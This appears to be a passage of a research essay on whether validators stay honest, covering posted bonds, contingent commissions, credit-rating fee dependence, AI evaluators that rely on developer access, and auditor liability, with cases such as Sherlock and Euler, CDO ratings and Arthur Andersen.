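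Even when a sponsor keeps a large stake, that stake can give it a reason to keep losses off the record. In *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025) studied pools of short-term commercial property loans whose sponsors keep about 18% of each deal. If recorded losses grow too large, cash due to the sponsor goes to the other investors instead. Sponsors often bought troubled loans back from the pool at full price. Those that also controlled the companies managing the loans changed the terms of more loans and recorded fewer defaults. Buybacks protect the other investors from losses for as long as the sponsor can afford them, but they make the pool's record look better than its loans deserve. Similarly, a validator could settle a client's claim privately, and other customers would never learn that the endorsed system had failed.

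### Posted bonds: Sherlock and Euler

A bond held by someone else avoids some of these problems, because the validator cannot sell it and customers may be able to check the balance. Sherlock, a company that audits the code of financial programs on blockchains, offers something similar. It promises to pay if a program it has audited is hacked, and it backs this promise with a pool of money from depositors, who earn a return for taking the risk.

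One of the programs was Euler, which takes deposits and makes loans without a bank. In March 2023 a hacker took $197 million from it. Euler allowed users to donate part of their deposits to its reserves without checking that they could still cover their debts. The hacker borrowed heavily, used this flaw to push an account into insolvency, and collected the discount that Euler offered to anyone who took over an insolvent account. Sherlock had missed the flaw. Omniscia, another firm that had audited Euler, said it had examined only the connection to an outside data service, so its endorsement did not cover the code that failed.

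Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million and had paid $3.3 million of it by the next day, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Insurance claims and lawsuits usually take far longer to pay out. Sherlock said no crypto auditor had ever paid back millions for a flaw it had missed. But the $4.5 million covered only 2.3% of the loss. Euler's cover was nominally up to $7 million, but a further limit tied to the size of the pool reduced it. Even the full $7 million would have been less than 4% of what the hacker took.

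Most of the money Euler's users got back came from the hacker, who returned it under pressure (Roberts, 2023, *How an elite team pressured a hacker to return 200m he stole*). The following month, Zellic reviewed the code that would let users reclaim the recovered funds (*Euler*, 2023).

The payment left Sherlock with $2.9 million to back $16.5 million of cover for other clients, or about 18 cents per dollar promised, as DL News reported in *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%*. A 90% fall implies that the pool held nearly $30 million a year earlier, so the Euler claim accounts for only about a sixth of the drop. The balance when a client's cover began was therefore a poor guide to what would back it later. Several clients also relied on the same money, and the first large claim used up most of what was left.

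It is hard to tell from one case whether the bond made Sherlock more careful. Sherlock had a reason to find the flaw, and had offered $500,000 to anyone who reported a critical one in Euler. It may have looked as hard as it could and still missed the flaw.

### Contingent commission

A *managing general agent* designs, prices and sells insurance for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. The agent normally earns a fixed commission on the premiums and, like AIUC, may also earn a contingent commission.

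Suppose an agent sells $5 million of insurance in a year. Ordinary claims, expenses and the fixed commission use up $4 million, and the agent receives 10% of the remaining $1 million, or $100,000. If one more client has a $5 million leak, the profit turns into a $4 million loss. The agent loses its $100,000 and the insurer bears the rest of the $5 million. A second leak of the same size would cost the insurer another $5 million and the agent nothing. Some contracts carry losses forward and deduct them when calculating the agent's share in later years, so the agent has more to lose.

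In the worked example, this agent earns $200,000 in fees and fixed commission for endorsing a client and can forfeit at most $100,000. An unsafe system fails 10% of the time, and half of the failures are traced to the endorsement, so the agent's expected loss from endorsing an unsafe client is 0.1 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $5,000. Even if the system were certain to fail and investigators were certain to trace the failure to the endorsement, the agent would lose $100,000 and keep $200,000, so no failure rate is high enough for the potential forfeiture alone to make it refuse.

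With this fee, the validator has a financial reason to turn unsafe clients away only if it has more than $4 million at stake. The commission accounts for $100,000 of that, so the remaining $3.9 million or more has to come from future business it would lose.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how the prospect of future business can deter cheating. Their reasoning resembles Strausz's about bribes, but applies to any seller that could save money by supplying poor quality. The profit such a seller expects from repeat customers acts as a *hostage*, something valuable that it forfeits if it cheats and those customers leave.

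DeAngelo (1981) applied the idea to auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. Changing auditors is expensive for a company, and a new auditor needs time to learn the business, so the existing auditor can earn more than its costs. An auditor that hides a problem for one client risks losing the profit from its other clients if they find out. Auditors with many clients should therefore be harder to corrupt. But the auditor also has a reason to hide the problem, since it may lose that client by being honest.

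We can work out how much business the managing general agent would have to lose. At a 10% annual discount rate, $3.9 million is worth about the same as $390,000 a year forever. If each client brings in $50,000 of profit a year, the agent must expect a traced failure to drive away about eight clients for good. That is plausible for an agent with 80 clients, which would lose one in ten. An agent with ten clients would have to expect nearly all of them to leave, and an agent with five doesn't have enough business to lose.

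This kind of discipline is weak when failures are rare. If unsafe systems failed 1% of the time instead of 10%, the agent would need $40 million at stake, or an expected loss of about 80 clients. Slow discovery also weakens it. Discounted at 10% a year, a loss ten years away weighs only 39% as much as a loss today, so even with a 10% failure rate the agent would have to expect to lose about 21 clients instead of eight. The people who approved the system may also have left by then and kept their bonuses.

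A very large client can make even a big agent careless. If one client pays $2 million instead of $200,000, the agent again needs $40 million at stake before it will refuse, and refusing may also cost it that client's fees in later years.

The corporate loan market suggests that reputation can work. A bank that arranges a large loan for a company usually shares it with other lenders. Economists long assumed that the arranger kept a portion to show the others that the loan was sound. *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2020) tested this using official US records of 71,007 loans made between 1993 and 2018. Arrangers sold their entire share of only 3% of credit lines but 48% of loans aimed at institutional investors such as funds, often within days. An earlier version, *The Myth of the Lead Arranger's Share*, put the figure for institutional loans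 at over 70%.

The loans that arrangers sold performed no worse than the ones they kept, even among similarly risky loans from the same bank in the same quarter. This differs from the mortgage results, and Blickle and colleagues offer several explanations. Many arrangers still had money at risk through other loans to the same company, though for 17% of the institutional loans the arranger had practically no money at risk at some point. An arranger may also be unable to sell a loan if bad news about the borrower arrives during the sale, so it is exposed for a short time even if it plans to keep none of the loan. And when an arranger's loans went bad, its share of later business fell, as it must for reputation to work as a bond.

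Lenders find out that a loan has failed as soon as the borrower misses a payment, which happened with about 2.6% of the loans in the sample. They also know which bank arranged the loan and can avoid that bank's next deal. A retailer whose AI agent leaks records may not find out for months, if ever, and other retailers may never learn who endorsed the agent.

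## Fee dependence: the credit rating agencies, and AI evaluators who need access

Credit rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest. In 1995 Thomas McGuire of Moody's called preserving its track record the company's "bread and butter" (quoted in Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). But the agencies also earn most of their money from the borrowers they grade. This is *fee dependence*, a validator's reliance on income, repeat business or access granted by the party it judges. Economists have compared thousands of ratings with what later happened to the debts, so the agencies' record is a good test of whether concern for reputation can outweigh fee dependence.

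### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A company that sells bonds (the *issuer*) pays the rating agency a large fee for the first rating and a smaller one each year after that. In February 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, S&P earned $212,500 for rating a $500 million bond. Frequent issuers could negotiate discounts. Investors read the ratings for free.

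Until the 1970s, the agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription, and had trouble stopping subscribers from passing them on. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. The economist Lawrence White, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, noted that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Issuers had good reason to pay, because many banks, insurers and pension funds face rules based on ratings that limit what they may hold or set how much capital they need.

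An agency typically collects its full fee only if it issues the rating, though it sometimes gets a smaller payment for work on an unpublished rating. An issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can therefore decline it and try another agency, a practice called *rating shopping*.

### How shopping and fees inflate ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that shopping can make published ratings too generous even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security has a 4% chance of default, and each agency is equally likely to estimate 2%, 4% or 6%. One agency's estimates are right on average. But if the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the lower estimate, the published figure averages 3.1%. With three agencies it averages 2.7%. If the security were easier to judge, so that the estimates were 3.5%, 4% or 4.5%, shopping between two agencies would lower the average only to 3.8%.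 Shopping therefore helps the issuer most when the product is complex and there are many agencies to choose from.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, consider agencies that may also lie. In their model, an agency forms an imperfect judgement of whether an investment is good or bad. It gets its fee only if it reports "good", because no issuer buys a bad rating. If the agency calls an investment good after privately judging it bad, and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates the rating when

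fee > e × p × R

where e is the probability that its judgement is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the future profit it would lose. This is the upper half of the separating condition for a validator whose only exposure is its reputation.

Suppose the fee is $500,000, the agency judges correctly 90% of the time, and 20% of bad investments default. The agency will be honest if it has more than about $2.8 million of future profit to lose. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments default, that threshold rises to about $11.1 million.

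Ratings inflation also requires some investors to believe the rating. In the model, sophisticated investors see through an inflated rating, while "trusting" investors take it at face value, as a fund manager might if their pay depends little on how the investments perform. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues expect investors to check less in boom times, when defaults are also rare and lies are hard to detect.

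Adding a second agency has opposing effects in this model. A second good rating raises the price of a security by less than the first did, so each agency gains less by lying. But each agency probably has less future profit to protect, and the issuer can choose to buy only the rating it prefers. Under a broad range of conditions, investors and issuers together do better with one agency than with two. Strausz's theory of bribed certifiers has a similar implication.

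### What happened when S&P started charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which allows a direct test of the fee's effect on ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

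Jiang and colleagues report in a summary of the study that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. That was enough to cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the rise, because Moody's was grading the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect a higher fee or where the issuer had weaker credit and so had more to gain.

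Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and reached a more favourable conclusion. An issuer that has a contract with an agency may tell the agency things it would not tell the public. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better and quicker at predicting default than investor-paid ones. If this is right, S&P's ratings rose partly because S&P had learned good news.

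Both accounts can be true, because an issuer's cooperation can improve an agency's evidence while the issuer's money makes the agency more generous. Weak borrowers may have had both the most private information to share and the strongest wish for a better grade, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found fits either account. Cutting the tie between a validator and its client could therefore make the validator less well informed as well as less biased.

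### Whether a third agency made ratings worse

For most of the 20th century, Moody's and S&P dominated the ratings market. Fitch was an old but much smaller agency. In a typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how competition affected Moody's and S&P.

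Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with "investment grade" ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

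Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth keeping. Fitch might instead have grown in industries where default was harder to predict, but accounting figures predicted default as well in those industries as elsewhere. Issuers shopping for better ratings is not a good explanation either, since S&P and Moody's rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays.

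By contrast, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens the evidence that competition made ratings more generous more directly than the evidence that it made them worse at predicting default. It is therefore still uncertain whether competition damaged ordinary corporate ratings.

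### Mortgage debt, where the pressure was greatest

The agencies depended much more on issuers in *structured finance*, the business of packaging loans into securities. In 2005, structured finance earned them 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds did, according to a summary of research in the Review of Finance. In a sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that just 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

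Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs (pools of repackaged debt). They compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA, the top grade, under one large agency's risk model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. According to their 2009 draft, 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

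The agency increased the AAA share most for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs that came out worst, 42.6% of the deal qualified for AAA under the model, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the best fifth, 85.3% qualified and the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with very different risks therefore looked more alike than they should have.

Neither the experience of the CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained these adjustments, though either could be a good reason to overrule a model that omits it. CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The draft estimates that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA portions would on average have been rated BBB, the lowest investment grade.

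*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) also comes close to the ideal comparison between two validators with the same skill and different incentives. It compares two departments of a single agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards. Neither changes in the underlying assets nor the time between the departments' reports explained the gap. CDOs were more likely to be downgraded later when the ratings department had been more favourable than the monitoring department.

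If fees were behind this generosity, an agency should favour the issuers that bring it the most business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 672 deals, nearly all of them European, issued between 1999 and 2011. They measured how much business each issuer gave each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland split its business about equally. This variation let them separate how an agency treated a client from the general quality of the client's deals. They also adjusted for late payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as cash reserves.

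Agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau converted each deal's ratings into the interest margin that investors would normally demand for them. When an issuer and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, that margin was lower by 41% of the average. The effect was stronger for complex deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, which is consistent with Bolton and colleagues' model. Issuers may also have taken more business to agencies whose methods suited their products, which would produce a similar correlation without any deliberate favour. But the US Justice Department cited a 2004 S&P memorandum that gave client-relationship staff a role in discussing rating criteria.

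Issuers may have shopped for the most generous agency, or the agencies may have changed their ratings to match one another. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found suggestive evidence of shopping. CDO slices rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if some issuers had turned down a worse opinion. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one rating, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. It also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when their competitor had more lenient assumptions. A second opinion is worth much less when both validators depend on the same client and each can see what the other is willing to accept.

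### What the agencies paid

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. When mortgage borrowers began to default, the rating agencies downgraded these securities in huge numbers. More than 11,000 of the downgrades were to securities that had been rated AAA. Banks and bond insurers that held or guaranteed such debt lost heavily.

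The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Four members dissented. The commission's conclusions say the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, so even the majority did not blame the crisis on bad ratings alone.

Legal penalties took much longer. The Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013, as DS News reported. On 3 February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, shared between the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*. *S.&P. to Pay $1.38 Billion for Once Rave Ratings of Toxic Mortgages* (Breslow, 2015) describes the settlement as the first of its kind for a rating agency.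 Moody's settled in January 2017 for about $864 million.

These are large sums, but the agencies had earned much more. Moody's total revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007. If it grew at a steady rate, the company took in about $7.2 billion between 2004 and 2007, and the $864 million settlement was 12% of that. Bolton and colleagues cite an operating margin of over 50%, which would make the settlement equal to about nine months of operating profit at the 2007 level. The delay reduced the deterrent further. At a 10% annual discount rate, $864 million due in 2017 was equivalent to about $300 million in 2006.

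The settlement came to 1.6 basis points of the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's had rated since 2000. By comparison, S&P's top list price for rating corporate bonds was 4.25 basis points. The comparison is rough because prices differed between agencies and products. But a penalty smaller than the fee cannot by itself make a validator refuse to endorse a claim, which is also the weakness of the managing general agent's contingent commission.

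Investors could also sue the agencies, and the agencies lost business when much of the market for complex mortgage securities disappeared. But few customers found a substitute for them. At the end of 2025, the same three agencies still accounted for about 93% of outstanding ratings in the US.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) tested whether the settlements changed the agencies' behaviour by studying corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Disney, for example, had a $2.25 billion credit line on which a downgrade from A to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year, while one from A+ to A would have cost it nothing. An agency that ignored its clients' wishes would be equally willing to make either downgrade if the facts supported it.

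Instead, the agencies were less willing to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points less likely, or 26% below the average rate. The pattern held within individual loans over time, so it does not simply reflect which companies chose such loans. It was strongest for potentially more profitable clients when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. It was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the settlements weakened it.

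Their results also support the distinction between sophisticated and trusting investors. The banks that made the loans charged higher interest when the agency's conflict of interest was greater, and were more likely to sell those loans. The funds and other investors that later traded the loans demanded less compensation for the conflict than the banks did.

### What fees do not explain

S&P said it regretted failing, as many others had, to predict how fast and how far the housing market would fall, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. This defence has some merit. CDO models depended heavily on assumptions about house prices and how many borrowers would default at once, and small errors in these assumptions had large effects. Some mortgage lenders had relaxed their standards or accepted fraudulent applications, and agencies do not audit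 the information issuers give them. An honest agency with the same models and data would probably have given many bad ratings too.

But honest error does not explain the differences between clients and departments well. A mistaken forecast of house prices should affect the ratings of an agency's best and smallest clients alike if their deals are similar. It also should not make the division that rates new deals more optimistic than another department. These comparisons suggest that fees contributed to the failure, though they may account for only part of it.

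Reputation seems to have worked better for ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Bias in corporate ratings also looks fairly small. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category after it began charging issuers, whereas the gap between AAA and BBB in the CDO study is three whole categories.

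A 2009 model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, which Bolton and colleagues describe, helps explain the difference. In the model, an agency can build a reputation with accurate ratings and later exploit it by selling inflated ones. It has less reason to stay honest when more of its business comes from complex products. During the boom, S&P and Moody's could profit from rating CDOs while relying on the trust earned over decades of grading companies.

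Companies that issue corporate bonds also cannot easily suppress a bad opinion, because an agency can rate them from their published accounts even if they refuse to pay. But issuers of structured debt can avoid a rating by withholding details of the underlying loans, so an agency that offends one loses both the fee and the information it needs to form an opinion.

### Evaluators who depend on access

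AI evaluators face a similar problem, even when they charge the developer nothing. Anyone can test a released AI model as an ordinary user, much as an agency can rate a company from its accounts. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, or to see training records and internal safety decisions. Only a few developers work at the frontier, so an evaluator shut out by one cannot easily replace it.

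The contracts that grant this access are mostly confidential, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer could release a model before the evaluator has finished, exclude the tests most likely to go badly, or keep an unfavourable report private, which would have the same effect as declining a bad rating. The contracts don't show how often developers use this influence.

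Suppose a non-profit evaluator takes no money from a developer, but $1 million a year of its grants depends on testing that developer's models before release. It believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of losing access for two years by 20 percentage points. Publishing a harsh report would therefore cost it an expected $400,000 (0.2 × $2 million). For an evaluator that cares only about money, this is the same incentive as a $400,000 fee for a mild report.

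If an unsafe system fails 10% of the time, and one in five failures is traced to the mild report, the evaluator would need more than $20 million at stake for the harsh report to be in its financial interest. An evaluator with an annual budget of $5 million probably has far less than that to lose. It may publish the harsh report anyway because its staff care about safety or the truth. In that case, the report deserves trust because of the staff's motives and competence, and the evaluator's financial exposure adds very little.

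An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the developer one day. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. To keep developers from steering the results, they want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors.

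Disclosure alone may not be enough. Investors had known since the 1970s that issuers paid for ratings, and many still took the ratings at face value. A retailer would not know how much to discount an evaluator's report after learning that the evaluator depends on the developer for access.

Guaranteed access would reduce the pressure more directly. If the evaluator in the example had a firm right to test the developer's next models regardless of what it published, a harsh report might add only one percentage point to the chance of being shut out. The expected cost of publishing would fall to $20,000, and $1 million at stake would be enough. The evaluator would also keep the inside information that makes its report worth reading. It would lose that information if it protected its independence by refusing to work with developers.

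If the developer paid for the work, the guarantee would also have to cover fees. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors themselves. An auditor that reports serious problems could then lose both its access and its next contract, and either would be hard to replace because there are so few frontier developers.

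## Legal liability and appointment: the record of auditors

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, just as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. But courts have long held auditors liable for false opinions, and in some countries claimants can take an auditor's own savings. Auditors are therefore the best place to look for evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit can keep a paid validator honest.

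### What an auditor can lose in court

An audit opinion states whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. If the opinion is wrong, the company can sue the auditor, often through a bankruptcy trustee or liquidator. Investors' rights vary by country. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over seriously false accounts in the offering documents, and the auditor must show that it took reasonable care. People who later buy the same shares on the stock market must prove that the auditor deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

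The House of Lords limited auditors' liability under English law in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Since then, an auditor has normally owed a duty of care to the company and its shareholders as a group, but not to individuals who rely on the accounts when buying shares. A retailer that relies on an auditor's report about an AI agent could similarly be owed no duty, because the auditor's contract is with the agent's maker.

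Some rules can make an auditor pay for more harm than it caused. Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one of the parties at fault. *Auditors' liability conundrum*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives an example. A court finds a thieving employee 80% responsible for a loss, a software company 10% and the auditor 10%. The employee has no money and the software company has closed, so the auditor pays everything.

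Other rules reduce the auditor's exposure. According to an article from the HKICPA, Hong Kong's accountancy body, the auditor's insurance pays first, then the firm pays from its own assets, and in a traditional partnership the claimant can finally pursue the personal assets of all the partners. Many firms have removed part of this personal liability by becoming *limited liability partnerships* (LLPs) or companies.

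| Legal form | Firm's capital | Negligent partner's personal wealth | Other partners' personal wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional partnership | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Limited liability partnership | At risk | At risk | Protected |
| Limited company | At risk | Protected | Protected |

*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) gives the example of a firm with $50 million of capital that faces a $150 million claim. In a traditional partnership, the partners could lose all $50 million and up to $100 million of their own money. In an LLP, the firm's capital is still at risk, but only the negligent partner could lose personal money. If that partner has $3 million, claimants can collect at most $53 million, apart from any insurance.

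Legislators and clients can reduce exposure further. A 1995 American law made it harder to sue auditors over securities, and since 2008 British companies have been able to agree to limit their auditor's liability. Insurance also reduces exposure. In the earlier example, a validator that charged $200,000 needed more than $4 million at stake before it would refuse unsafe systems. An auditor that charges the same fee but pays only the first $250,000 of a claim, with insurance covering the rest, has far less than that at stake, unless a claim would also drive away clients or raise its premiums.

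Very large firms have the opposite problem. Lennox and Li report that open claims against the six biggest firms in Britain rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and insurers became unwilling to cover them. They also cite a 2006 estimate that an award of €200 million to €400 million could bring down one of the four largest British firms. Those firms therefore had a great deal to lose, as Arthur Andersen's collapse had shown a few years earlier.

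### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Its client Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, with $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was Andersen's largest account, according to K&L Gates' case note *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*.

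Some of Enron's most damaging accounting involved a group of entities named the Raptors. The Raptors promised to cover losses on investments that Enron held, but they depended on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. If the investments and Enron's shares fell together, the Raptors could not pay. In the meantime, Enron kept the losses out of its reported profits.

Enron closed the Raptors in autumn 2001 and recorded a pre-tax loss of $711 million. It also cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, because its auditor, Andersen, had decided that an accounting method Andersen had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), criticised Enron's board for letting its outside auditor also sell it consulting and internal audit services. The subcommittee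 recommended that companies bar auditors from auditing their own work.

An earlier investigation by a committee of Enron's directors, *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), concluded that the evidence suggested Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities. Andersen had earned $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships at the centre of the scandal (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). Andersen dismissed the report as Enron's attempt to shift the blame. It had reason to question the committee's independence, because Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee while Enron was using the Raptors. The Senate inquiry, which had no such conflict, blamed the directors heavily but also found fault with Andersen's role.

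As Enron's troubles became public in October 2001, Andersen's staff began destroying documents. At a meeting of 89 employees, a partner urged everyone to follow the firm's document policy. The partner said that if staff destroyed papers under that policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great", according to the court opinion quoted in CCBJ. On 16 October Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, suggested that David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, delete from a memo any words that might imply Andersen thought an Enron press release was misleading. Four days later Temple told the firm's crisis team to follow the document policy, and Duncan then told the Enron team to do the same, according to *Significant Meaninglessness*. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a subpoena, according to Mondaq's *Arthur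 Andersen's Victory*.

Enron dismissed Andersen in January 2002. In March the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing the SEC's inquiry, and many clients left. A jury convicted Andersen in June. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005 because the trial judge had not told jurors they needed to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that the firm had by then shrunk from 28,000 American employees to a skeleton crew.

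Andersen lost almost everything because its clients left after prosecutors accused it of destroying evidence, not because a court made it pay for a false audit opinion. If the Enron team had kept its papers, Andersen would still have faced lawsuits over Enron's accounts, but it might have survived them.

### Why a firm with so much to lose signed

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. DeAngelo's theory of auditor reputation predicts that a firm with so many other clients to lose will be hard to corrupt. But Duncan and the Houston office depended far more on Enron than the rest of the firm did.

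Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 equal partners, and one client brings in $20 million of profit a year. The client wants the firm to approve misleading accounts. Approving them carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm $1 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, so the firm should refuse.

The partner in charge of the client earns an extra $600,000 a year for keeping it. If a scandal breaks, the partner loses $3 million in future earnings and $1 million as a one-thousandth share of the firm's $1 billion loss. At a 10% chance of scandal, the expected loss is $400,000, so a partner who cares only about money signs. If claimants could also take $3 million of the partner's savings, the expected loss would be $700,000 and the partner would refuse, even though the firm's potential loss would be the same.

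A firm can reduce this problem by giving someone outside the client team the final say. Andersen had specialists for this purpose, but its Houston team, which had the most to gain from Enron, could overrule them. One specialist, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

Investors may also have judged Andersen's audits by the office that did them. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) reports Chaney and Philipich's finding that in the three days after the firm disclosed the shredding, its other clients lost about 2% of their market value, but clients of the Houston office lost about 4%. Many Houston companies were in the energy business, however, so some of the extra loss may have been unrelated to their auditor.

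Andersen's partners may have thought a collapse very unlikely, so even a huge potential loss may have had little effect on them. One scandal also does not show that liability is useless, because the public hears about false accounts that an auditor approved but seldom about those that an auditor made a client correct.

### Whether liability makes auditors more careful

Investors seem to value the right to sue an auditor. Laventhol and Horwath, a large American accounting firm, went bankrupt in November 1990 because of lawsuits against it. Menon and Williams (1994), in *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices*, found that the share prices of the firm's clients fell on the news. Their explanation is that a share in an audited company includes a claim on the auditor if the accounts prove false, and that claim is worth little once the auditor has no money.

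The evidence from another case is weaker. California's accountancy board considered revoking Ernst & Young's licence over its work for Lincoln Savings and Loan, a failed lender at the centre of a fraud scandal. In *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm*, Pacini and Hillison found only limited evidence that the shares of the firm's other clients fell when the possible revocation became known. But Ernst & Young could still pay claims, so its clients' shareholders had less to fear than the shareholders of Laventhol's clients.

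Both studies are about what investors expect to recover. An investor can value compensation from an auditor without believing that the threat of paying it makes the auditor careful. To test whether the threat has that effect, researchers have looked at what auditors do when their liability changes.

Britain began allowing limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 2001. Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits by 95 firms from 1999 to 2008. Of these firms, 38 became LLPs and 57 kept unlimited liability. They compared changes at the firms that switched with changes at those that did not, which removes the effect of any constant differences between the firms.

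In theory, switching to an LLP could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to watch their colleagues, because they can no longer lose their homes over a colleague's mistakes. But they have more reason to be careful in their own audits, because being careful now guarantees that they keep their homes.

Lennox and Li found no significant change in audit quality. Auditors who had switched were about as likely as before to issue a *modified opinion*, which warns readers of a problem with the accounts. Their clients' *abnormal accruals* didn't change significantly either. These are the part of reported profit that neither cash nor normal business patterns explain, and they can be a sign of manipulation. The firms didn't lose market share or have to cut their fees.

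The auditors did take on more risk. The share of their fees from publicly listed companies, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points. A validator that limits its liability might similarly keep its standards for each client but accept clients it would previously have refused.

The firms chose whether and when to switch to limited liability, so some may have switched because they already planned to change their business. LLPs also had to publish their own accounts. Most needed another firm to audit those accounts, and some lost clients to that firm. Of the 11 firms that told Lennox and Li why they had kept unlimited liability, eight said they wanted to keep their accounts private, so keeping it was not necessarily a sign that a firm was confident in its audits.

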